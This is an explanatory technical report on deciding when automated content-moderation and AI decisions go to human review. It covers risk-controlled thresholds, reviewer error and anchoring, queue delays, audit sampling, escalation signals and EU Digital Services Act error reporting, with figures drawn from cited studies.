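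Because of this protection, Learn then Test approves fewer thresholds. At the 5% limit, it approved a threshold in only 10 of the 47 combinations. But it isn't always the most cautious option. On the dataset where Jev's share was 3.3%, Learn then Test raised the proportion of harmless prompts allowed from 68.7% to 96.8% while staying within the limit.

Conformal risk control offers a different guarantee. For routing, the operator can count a loss of 1 whenever the system automates a wrong decision and 0 otherwise. With $n$ labelled decisions, the operator chooses the loosest rule for which

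$$\frac{\text{automated errors}+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 999 labelled decisions and a limit of 1%, the rule may automate at most 9 errors. The method assumes that the labelled decisions and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Each looser rule must also automate everything the stricter rules do. The chance that the next decision is both automated and wrong is then at most 1%, averaged over all the labelled samples the operator might have drawn. The rule the operator chose can exceed 1%. The limit is a share of all decisions, so if the system automates half of them, up to 2% of the automated ones can be wrong on average.

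### Low overall error, high error on the cases that matter

A rule can meet its overall limit and still be wrong about most of the rare cases it automates. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in *DELISTBENCH*, where language models searched the web to determine whether a company had announced by the end of 2020 that its shares would be removed from a stock exchange, and if so, when and why. A third of the 1,200 records were true delistings, and the rest were companies that announced a delisting later or remained listed.

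Yao and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict whether a record was wrong from the model's stated confidence, number of cited sources, response time and other signals. They trained it on 600 records and used another 300 to choose the loosest cut-off that kept the error rate among accepted records at or below 5%. The table shows the results on the last 300, where a delisting counted as correct only if the exact date and general reason were also right.

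| Model | Records accepted, out of 300 | Error among accepted records | True delistings accepted, out of 95 | Error among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 177 | 6.8% | 17 | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 197 | 2.5% | 9 | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83 | 1.2% | 2 | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 218 | 3.7% | 18 | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 106 | 2.8% | 3 | 66.7% |

The percentages imply 29 errors among the 781 accepted records, and 28 of them were among the 49 true delistings. The average error rate was low because most accepted records were for companies that had not been delisted, where the model only had to answer "no". The percentages for delistings are imprecise, since each is based on at most 18 records, but the pattern is the same for all five models.

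GPT-5.6 Luna also exceeded the 5% target overall. Yao and colleagues point out that their target was not a guarantee, but using Learn then Test to limit only the overall error rate would not have solved the main problem. An operator needs a separate error limit for the cases that matter, and enough labelled examples of those cases to test it.

Yao and colleagues recommend clearing low-risk negatives automatically and checking every predicted delisting. This would catch wrong dates and reasons, but not delistings the model missed. They therefore recommend requiring the system to find a minimum share of true delistings. The equivalent in moderation is requiring the system to find a minimum share of harmful posts, in addition to limiting its overall error rate.

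### When many decisions have the same score

Even a well-chosen target can lead to unnecessary reviews if the confidence score takes only a few values. Suppose a model states a confidence of 100% on 600 of 1,000 cases, 95% on 300 and 90% on 100. With a confidence cutoff, the operator can review 0, 100, 400 or all 1,000 cases. If 100 reviews are too few to meet the accuracy target, the next option is 400, even if 150 would have been enough.

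*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 16 AI agents that audited hospital records. An agent might decide whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, then state its confidence. The researchers assumed that people would resolve 90% of the reviewed cases correctly. On 375 cases, they chose the confidence threshold that needed the fewest reviews to reach 81% accuracy, 5 points above the target of 76%. They then tested it on another 375 cases. An agent qualified only if the lower end of the 95% confidence bound for accuracy was at least 76%.

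| Agent | Accuracy without review | AUROC of stated confidence | Share of cases reviewed | Accuracy with review | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | Yes |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 80.9% | Yes |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% | Yes |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | Only with full review |
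| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | No |

Claude Sonnet 5 needed fewer reviews than GPT-5.4 at almost the same accuracy, which Chatrath and colleagues attribute to its better error ranking. But Qwen needed nearly twice as many reviews as MiniMax, although the two were equally accurate and Qwen ranked its errors better. No available threshold brought Qwen close to the target, so the chosen one overshot it by 11 points. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values, and no threshold met the requirement without sending every case to a person.

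GLM-5.2 needed the fewest reviews and narrowly exceeded the target, but its lower bound of 72.5% fell below it. The 5-point margin was meant to prevent such failures. Across all the targets the researchers tried, 95% of the chosen thresholds qualified with the margin and 46% without it.

A risk estimate could help by separating cases with the same confidence. In the example with 1,000 cases, the operator could review the 100 cases at 90% and the 50 riskiest at 95%, for 150 reviews instead of 400. The estimate would only have to rank the cases at 95% by their risk of error, and choosing 50 of them at random would also keep the total at 150. Chatrath and colleagues tested confidence alone, so the number of reviews a risk estimate would save in practice is unknown.

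## What reviewers add to the items they receive

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that reviewers are always right, but reviewers make mistakes, so review can make a decision worse as well as slower. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derived a condition for when review is worthwhile. It matches the earlier rule for passing an item to a second model. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements, but the reasoning also applies to moderation.

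Let $q$ be the probability that the automatic answer is right, $L$ the loss from a mistake, $c$ the cost of a review and $r$ the probability that the answer is still wrong after review. Accepting the automatic answer has an expected loss of $(1-q)L$, and review has an expected loss of $c + rL$. Review is therefore better when

$$q < 1 - r - \frac{c}{L}.$$

Suppose a review counts as a loss of 1 and a mistake as a loss of 100. If reviewers leave 2% of answers wrong, an automatic answer should be accepted only when its chance of being correct is above 97%. If they leave 10% wrong, that limit falls to 89%. Accepting an automatic answer with a 93% chance of being correct has an expected loss of 7. Sending the post to the first group of reviewers would reduce the expected loss to 3, but sending it to the second would raise it to 11.

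The relevant error rate, $r$, is how often reviewers are wrong on the items they receive, which are usually harder than average. Reviewers who are 98% accurate on a random sample may be much less accurate on doubtful posts. If experienced reviewers leave, as workers say has happened at Meta, $r$ rises and fewer items are worth sending to review.

Lonkar recommends recording whether a reviewer corrected a machine error, accepted one, changed a correct answer or passed the item on. An operator who counts only corrections will overestimate what reviewers add. The condition assigns the same loss to every mistake, so missing a threat counts the same as removing a harmless joke. The paper is theoretical and tests no reviewers.

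### Learning to defer

The condition requires an estimate of human error as well as model error. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argued in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* that comparing the average accuracy of experts and algorithms isn't enough to decide what to automate, because an organisation can assign some cases to each. They treated assigning the cases as an optimisation problem and found that better estimates of both kinds of error for each case could bring significant gains in medical applications.

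Learning to defer builds the division of work into a model's training. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained a classifier together with a rule that decides when to defer. If all mistakes cost the same, the aim is to minimise

$$P(\text{model decides and is wrong}) + P(\text{expert decides and is wrong}).$$

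Because the two parts are trained together, the classifier can specialize in the items it doesn't send to reviewers. For example, it can be less accurate on a dialect that reviewers understand well.

A computer can't easily minimise a count of mistakes, because small changes to a model usually leave the count the same. Mozannar and Sontag replaced the count with a smooth loss that generalises the usual $-\log p$. They proved that this loss is consistent, meaning that minimising it leads to the best deferral rule given enough data and a flexible enough model.

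Each training item needs the expert's decision and a correct answer from a separate source. An operator could have ordinary reviewers decide a random sample of items and ask a more careful panel to determine the correct answers. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on training with missing expert decisions and controlling how much work each expert gets. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes methods for several experts, which could let a platform also choose which reviewer gets each item.

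### Ideal and actual routing

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much routing could gain if people and models make different mistakes. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting unsafe plans by AI agents, detecting deception by language models, checking facts and judging bias. Three raters answered each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human decision.

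The table compares these decisions with those of Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. Some of the shares are calculated from the published totals.

| | People right | People wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 49.8% | 15.5% | 65.3% |
| Sonnet wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| Total | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% |

An ideal router would choose the right answer whenever either the model or the reviewers had it, and would reach 78.0% accuracy. Sending every item to reviewers would lower accuracy from 65.3% to 62.5%, because they would replace more of the model's correct answers than its wrong ones.

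Shi and colleagues tested rules for routing items between people and models across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human–model pairing. Some rules chose the answer from whichever of the two was more confident, some sent items below a confidence threshold to people, and others used both confidence scores to predict whether each was right. For each combination, they kept the rule that did best on the test data, which biases the comparison in favour of routing. Routing was still 0.3 percentage points worse on average than using the better of the two alone.

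Part of the explanation is that the scores rank errors weakly and are on different scales, so comparing them is a poor way to choose between two answers. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for the other model, Gemini, while agreement among the human raters had an AUROC of 0.64. Recalibration improved the scores on the pooled datasets, but calibration error within individual datasets remained between 0.14 and 0.18.

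People may also have struggled with the items on which the models were unsure. Overall, they corrected 37% of Sonnet's mistakes and made 24% of its correct answers wrong. If those rates held at every confidence level, review would improve accuracy in any group of items where Sonnet was wrong more than 39% of the time. Sonnet's confidence should be good enough to find such groups, so the lack of a consistent gain suggests that the rates varied with confidence. The AUROC may also partly reflect differences between easy and hard datasets, which wouldn't help to route items within one dataset.

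The researchers also trained several estimates of whether an answer was correct, including some that used hidden states, on Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model. They trained a router directly on whether the person or the model had been right. Some methods helped on some datasets, but none consistently beat the better of the person or the model alone.

Human errors were less correlated with model errors (0.41) than Sonnet's errors were with Gemini's (0.60), so people still added something that a second model did not. The results may not apply directly to moderation, because the researchers chose tasks that models found difficult and the raters were not trained moderators.

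### Reviewers who see the model's answer

Showing reviewers the model's answer can make them less likely to correct it, an effect called anchoring. Shi and colleagues compared unaided raters with raters who had one of two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with short reasons but no confidence scores. In the second, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about.

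| Help given | Human accuracy on all items | On items the model got wrong, without help | On items the model got wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Raters' accuracy across all items was 62.5% without help and higher with Gemini's help. The gain came from raters agreeing with Gemini more often when it was right, but they corrected far fewer of its mistakes. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. The researchers caution that these comparisons don't prove the help caused the changes.

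Anchoring is a particular problem when a risk estimate flags a confident error for review, because the reviewer sees a wrong label displayed with high confidence. An operator could ask for the reviewer's judgement before showing the label or the confidence. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this approach and cite earlier work in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw evidence without a verdict.

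#### Sensitivity review of government documents

McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*, found that sensitivity predictions helped inexperienced reviewers. Eight people with a background in politics or international relations looked for personal information and material that could damage international relations. Each reviewed 60 government documents in three batches, and a quarter of each batch was sensitive. One batch had no predictions, one had predictions from a simulated classifier that made mistakes, and one had perfect predictions.

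| Predictions shown | Sensitive documents found | Other documents correctly cleared | Reading speed, words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 68.3% | 151 |
| Imperfect | 57.5% | 80.0% | 260 |
| Perfect | 85.0% | 77.5% | 244 |

The imperfect classifier found 60% of the sensitive documents and correctly cleared 80% of the others. Reviewers who saw its predictions did almost exactly as well, so on average they didn't improve on its accuracy. Without predictions, reviewers were wrong about 41% of documents, compared with 25% for the classifier, so under Lonkar's condition, replacing its decisions with theirs wouldn't have been worthwhile even if review were free. With perfect predictions, reviewers still missed 15% of the sensitive documents.

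The reviewers and the classifier may have made mistakes on different documents, so these figures don't show that reviewers merely copied the predictions. Reviewers had to write a comment and mark the sensitive text, and they slowed down when they disagreed with the classifier. They agreed with it more often when the displayed confidence was high, but the differences between confidence levels were not statistically significant in this small group.

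Experts might add more, but some of the reviewers' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. One expert's judgement of each document counted as the correct answer, and an earlier study found only moderate agreement among experts.

#### Google's test on a live queue

Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, tested a language model on user reports at Google. About 90% of the reports in the queue were unfounded. On a sample of 2,700 items, the researchers estimated that the model could clear 41.5% without review while still sending 95.1% of the violations to people. If 10% of the sample broke the rules, the model would have cleared about 1,120 items, including 13 violations. The test ran in the background without affecting any decisions.

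In a separate trial, volunteer raters saw highlights on the words the model had identified as relevant to a violation. The share of violations they found rose by 9 percentage points, and the share of their violation decisions that were correct rose by 11. Review time didn't change significantly. These results are encouraging, but the researchers compared two weeks with highlighting to the two weeks before it, using different items. They also reported only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether raters missed more of the violations the model hadn't highlighted.

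A model can also check reviewers after they decide. In an offline test, Google's model disagreed with human raters on 7.4% of 80,000 decisions. The researchers re-examined 400 disagreements. For hate speech, they agreed with the model in 49% of cases and with the raters in 43%. For violent extremism, they agreed with the model in 34% and with the raters in 50%. The remaining cases lacked context. The researchers weren't trained raters, but the results suggest that having a second person review disagreements could catch human mistakes without showing the first reviewer the model's answer.

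### Delay

A few extra reviews can cause long delays if reviewers are already busy. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook used to test staffing changes before making them. In one example, moving a queue to another group of reviewers increased the work from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, with 1,660 hours available. The workload rose by only 3%, but the average time from a post's arrival to a decision rose from 189 to 1,343 seconds (about 3 to 22 minutes).

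Waiting times rose so much because spare time had fallen from 59 hours to 7. In simple queueing models, waiting time is roughly inversely proportional to spare capacity, so cutting spare time to about an eighth makes waits about eight times as long. These figures come from a simulation, and the change also affected which reviewers could take which posts. An operator adding a second signal should still check how it affects waiting times for the whole queue.

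Delay reduces the benefit of review if a harmful post stays visible while it waits. If half of its views come before a reviewer reaches it, review can prevent at most half of the harm. In the first example, with 2% of answers still wrong after review, this would lower the limit for $q$ from 0.97 to about 0.94. Hiding posts until they are reviewed prevents these early views but also delays harmless posts.

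Facebook could also change the order of review. One formula that Makhijani and colleagues tested multiplied a post's predicted views by a weight for civic, health or COVID-related content:

$$\text{priority} = \text{predicted views} \times \max(1, w_1p_1, w_2p_2, w_3p_3)$$

Here each $p$ is the probability that the post is about one of those topics, and each $w$ is that topic's weight. With a weight of 4, a post with 1,000 predicted views and a 90% chance of being about health would have a priority of 3,600. Reviewers would see it before an unrelated post with 3,000 predicted views. In the simulation, a weight of 4 achieved at least half of the possible increase in coverage of these topics and reduced overall coverage only modestly.

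### Repeated exposure to disturbing material

Better routing can expose reviewers to more disturbing material. When a model clears harmless posts, the remaining queue contains a higher share of harmful ones. In Google's test, the share of violations would have risen from about 10% to 16%, so a reviewer who handled the same number of posts would have seen about 60% more violations. Selecting posts by estimated risk can increase exposure much more. In the earlier comparison of ways to choose 30,000 extra posts for review, a random selection contained 90 harmful posts, while the posts with the highest risk estimates contained 1,600.

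Thomas and colleagues suggest letting the model act alone on the most obvious violations, so that people mainly see borderline cases. In their offline test on hate speech, the model could handle 60.6% of the violations this way, and 95% of the comments it flagged were violations. But half of the test comments broke the rules. If only 10% did, as in Google's queue of user reports, about 69% of the flagged comments would be violations, assuming the comments were otherwise similar. Protecting reviewers this way could therefore remove many more harmless posts.

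Thomas and colleagues didn't measure the effect on raters' well-being. An operator can account for exposure by setting a higher review cost for graphic material. Raising that cost from 1 to 5 would lower the limit in the first example from 0.97 to 0.93. The limit would rise again if mistakes on such material also had a higher cost.

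## How to test whether automated decisions are safe

An operator can measure the error rate of automatic decisions only by drawing some at random and having people check them. The checked decisions form an audit sample if the operator knows each decision's chance of being drawn.

It takes many checks to show that errors are rare. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ random checks is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

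$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 checks without an error, the true error rate could still be 3%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without an error, or about 4,700 with one error. On the hypothetical platform, 0.3% of automatically allowed posts are harmful, so an audit of 300 automatically allowed posts would find no harmful ones 41% of the time.

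### Checking some posts more heavily

An operator can sample new communities more heavily in an audit, as it can when collecting labels for a risk estimate. Suppose all 20,000 allowed posts in coded language come from these communities, and the operator doesn't know the code.

| Region | Allowed posts | Posts checked | Errors found | Posts each check represents | Estimated errors | 95% interval |
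|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New communities | 20,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 20 | 1,800 | 1,500 to 2,200 |
| Elsewhere | 880,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 440 | 880 | 100 to 3,200 |
| All | 900,000 | 3,000 | 92 | – | 2,680 | 1,800 to 5,000 |

The estimate weights each region by its size:

$$20{,}000\times\frac{90}{1{,}000}+880{,}000\times\frac{2}{2{,}000}=2{,}680$$

The weighted estimate is close to the true number of harmful posts, 2,700. Without the weights, 92 errors in 3,000 checks would give an estimate of 27,600, about ten times too many.

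Most of the uncertainty comes from the larger region, where one more error would raise the estimate by 440. A simple random sample of 3,000 posts would typically contain 9 errors and give an interval of about 1,200 to 5,100, which is only a little wider. But it would include just 67 posts from the new communities. If 6 of those were harmful, the error rate there could be from 3% to 19%. The separate sample narrows that range to 7% to 11%.

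Auditors' mistakes matter more when harm is rare. If auditors mistake one in every 1,000 harmless posts for harmful, they will wrongly count about two errors in the 2,000 checks elsewhere, doubling the estimate for that region. Having a second person review every apparent error would catch most of these mistakes and add little work.

### Comparing one signal with two

A fair test gives both routing rules the same number of reviews and uses decisions made later than any in the training data. The confidence-only rule should also get the same labelled data as the rule with a risk estimate, so that the operator can recalibrate confidence separately for each category, language and type of decision. Otherwise, the risk estimate could seem to add information when it only reflects that the classifier makes more mistakes in one language, and a separate threshold for that language would work just as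 well.

The two rules differ only on posts that one sends to review and the other doesn't, so the operator can check only those. In the earlier example with 30,000 extra reviews, the lowest-confidence posts included 600 harmful ones and the highest-risk posts included 1,600. Suppose the two selections share 5,000 posts, leaving 25,000 chosen only by confidence and 25,000 chosen only by risk. Auditors check 500 posts from each group and find 10 harmful ones in the confidence group and 30 in the risk group.

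The difference is 4 percentage points, or 1,000 harmful posts, with a 95% interval of about 400 to 1,600. The interval excludes zero, so the risk estimate probably helps, but the true gain could be less than half the measured difference.

An increase in the total number of harmful posts found can hide a loss in the category that matters most. Suppose the risk rule finds 1,020 more ordinary harmful posts but 20 fewer suicide threats. If missing an ordinary harmful post counts as 5 units of harm and missing a threat counts as 500, the rule prevents 5,100 units of harm but adds 10,000. The operator should therefore choose the categories and harm values before seeing the results, and check enough posts in each category to detect a loss.

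### Predicting an error and predicting that escalation helps

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, found that several of their own promising results were misleading. They wanted to know whether a small language model's uncertainty shows when to escalate a question to a larger model. Their signal, semantic entropy, comes from asking the small model the same question $k$ times and grouping answers that mean the same thing. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the signal is

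$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

Ten identical answers give 0. Ten answers that split 7, 2 and 1 give 0.35.

In the main test, versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters answered 250 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. The shares below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 28.4% | 8.8% |
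| Small model wrong | 20.0% | 42.8% |

The small model was wrong on 62.8% of the problems, but escalation would fix fewer than a third of those errors. It's hard to identify the fixable errors from the small model's answers alone, because the model may be just as uncertain about problems that both models get wrong. The next table gives the AUROC for each target.

| Signal | Small model is wrong | Escalation helps |
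|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.871 | 0.734 |
| Token probability | 0.647 | 0.648 |
| Both combined | 0.852 | 0.749 |
| Difficulty of the problem | 0.649 | 0.522 |

Pishehvar and colleagues used problem difficulty as a control, measuring it by the number of calculation steps in the reference solution, which a live system wouldn't have. Semantic entropy identified errors clearly better than difficulty did, so it was not just detecting hard problems. On a separate sample of 150 problems, semantic entropy performed about as well as it had on the first (0.863).

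Better ranking also led to better routing. Escalating the 56% of problems with the highest entropy gave an accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for escalating the same number at random and 48.4% for always using the large model. Routing by entropy beat the large model because it kept correct answers to some problems that the large model would have got wrong.

#### Five ways to misjudge a signal

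The researchers draw five lessons, each from a problem in their own experiments:

1. State what the signal predicts. On the same 250 problems, semantic entropy looks strong at finding errors and only moderate at finding useful escalations.
2. Compare the signal with what the question already reveals. On a set of artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy found errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. A score based only on the number of digits and operations got 0.839 and 0.830, without using a model.
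3. Check that routing could help at all. On the arithmetic problems, even a perfect router would have beaten the large model by only 2.1 percentage points. On PopQA, which asks about obscure facts, a pilot found no question that only the small model answered correctly. Both models lacked the knowledge to answer most of the questions.
4. Count the cost of the signal. If one answer from the large model costs as much as 12 from the small one, taking ten samples and escalating 56% of problems costs 16.7 units per problem, compared with 12 for always using the large model. With five samples and a combined signal, the researchers reached 50.8% accuracy for 9.8 units.
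5. Don't generalise from one dataset. Token probability was worse than chance at finding errors on the arithmetic problems (about 0.43) but better than chance on GSM8K.

A method that takes less compute also did much worse on another dataset. It looked up similar past questions and checked whether the large model had answered them correctly. Its AUROC for predicting the large model's success was 0.908 on arithmetic but 0.518 on GSM8K. Pishehvar and colleagues had predicted this drop. Similar-looking problems were almost always equally difficult in the arithmetic dataset, but not in GSM8K, so looking up similar questions revealed a problem's difficulty only in arithmetic.

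The researchers also trained a model on the small model's hidden states to predict when escalation helps. On arithmetic problems, AUROC rose from 0.733 with semantic entropy to 0.895 with the trained model, and accuracy rose from 57.7% to 61.5%. But the test had only 26 problems, so the accuracy gain is one more correct answer. The researchers also seem to have used the same 26 problems to decide which changes to keep, and they did not report the difficulty control for this test.

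None of these experiments involved moderation, but an operator could run the same checks with reviewers in place of the large model. A post's language, length and category could serve as the baseline that needs no extra work.

### Searching for unknown confident errors

A random audit estimates how many errors there are but finds few examples. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, developed a search that finds more errors with the same number of checks. It needs only the items, the classifier's labels and its confidence:

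1. Choose the label for which mistakes are most costly, such as "harmless", and collect the items that received it with high confidence. The researchers used a threshold of 0.65.
2. Divide these items into groups with similar features and similar confidence. Each group has a short description, such as posts that contain one word but not another.
3. Have a person check one item from each group.
4. Choose the next group to check by adding its average reward so far, $\bar u_i$, to a bonus for groups with few checks:

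$$\bar u_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_i}}$$

5. Check a random item from that group, update its average and repeat until the budget runs out.

Finding an error gives a reward of 1, minus a small deduction for the person's time. $N_i$ is the number of checks in group $i$, and $N$ is the total number of checks. Older checks count less as a group runs out of items.

The researchers created blind spots on purpose. They trained one classifier on photos of black dogs and of cats that weren't black, so it tended to call white dogs cats. They trained others on movie comments with some kinds of negative comment removed, or on electronics reviews before using them to classify book reviews. The budget allowed people to check 20% of the items the classifiers labeled with confidence.

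Errors were more concentrated in the method's groups than in random groups of the same sizes. On the photos, the full search got more reward than checking items at random, checking the least confident items, or checking the items least like the training data. It made few checks on white cats, which the classifier recognized, and many on white and brown dogs. When different rules for choosing where to look next were given the same groups, the method's rule was also best on two of the three text datasets, but a standard alternative did slightly better on the product reviews.

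The search works only if errors cluster and the available features can describe the clusters. Sarcasm, for example, might be harder to describe than a coded word. Removing whole subgroups from the training data also creates unusually clear clusters, so real blind spots may be harder to find. Because the search targets groups with many errors, the error rate among the items it finds would overstate the rate across the platform, so an operator still needs the random audit to estimate the overall rate.

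### Audits in practice

Anthropic found gaps in its safety classifiers by comparing their flags with a second model's ratings of the same conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that groups conversations with the Claude assistant by topic. A Claude model rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers compared each topic's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

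The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the cases where they disagreed were useful. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a group about unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and Dungeons & Dragons character statistics.

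The 60% and 31% are not detection rates, because some conversations in those groups may have been acceptable. The comparison also treated the model's ratings as correct and did not report the classifiers' confidence, so we don't know how many misses were confident errors. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't find rare problems, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

In June 2026, Meta described a more regular check on a system that classifies the company's own data for privacy. The system has to distinguish, for example, between a field called "age" that holds a person's age and one that holds the time a temporary file has left. Fixed rules handle about 85% of cases, and a language model handles the rest. Every night, a separate process samples decisions already in use and compares them with labels that people have reviewed.

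Meta keeps those human labels separate from the model's own output. In one case, the human labels showed that the system was drifting away from the policy, even though changes to it had seemed like improvements when engineers scored it against the model's earlier labels. Meta also measures how many items of each sensitive type the system finds. One classifier missed many examples of a rare sensitive type but still had high overall accuracy because it labeled almost everything non-sensitive.

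Some cases go to a person even when the model's confidence is fairly high. These include rare types of sensitive content where a miss would have serious consequences, and decisions that change when engineers remove one weak piece of evidence. Meta published no error rates or sample sizes, so its account shows how such an audit can work but not how well the system performs.

### What platforms must report in the EU

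The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish some of these measurements. Under Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, services that use any automated moderation must report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Services must also report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. Most small companies are exempt, while very large platforms must report at least every six months.

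The law allows very different calculations. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the law doesn't specify which data to use or how to determine the correct answers. They add that ordinary accuracy is a poor measure when one class is rare. Software that allowed every post on the hypothetical platform would be 98% accurate. The platform could report its own system's error rate as 0.3%, the share of allowed posts that are harmful, or as 13.5%, the share of harmful posts that the system allows automatically.

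Reports have since become more uniform. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) set common reporting periods and machine-readable templates, including a section on automated moderation and its accuracy. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the first reports in this format appeared in February 2026. Services including X, Snapchat and YouTube published more in August. To compare their error rates, a reader would need to know which decisions each company checked, whether it chose them at random and who determined the correct answers.

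Outsiders can also look at user appeals for signs that a platform is removing harmless material. After a spike in Meta's enforcement actions, the DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* examined how many users appealed and how often they won, to see whether such removals had increased. The number of appeals had stayed level. Appeals against removals can't show how many harmful posts a system left up.
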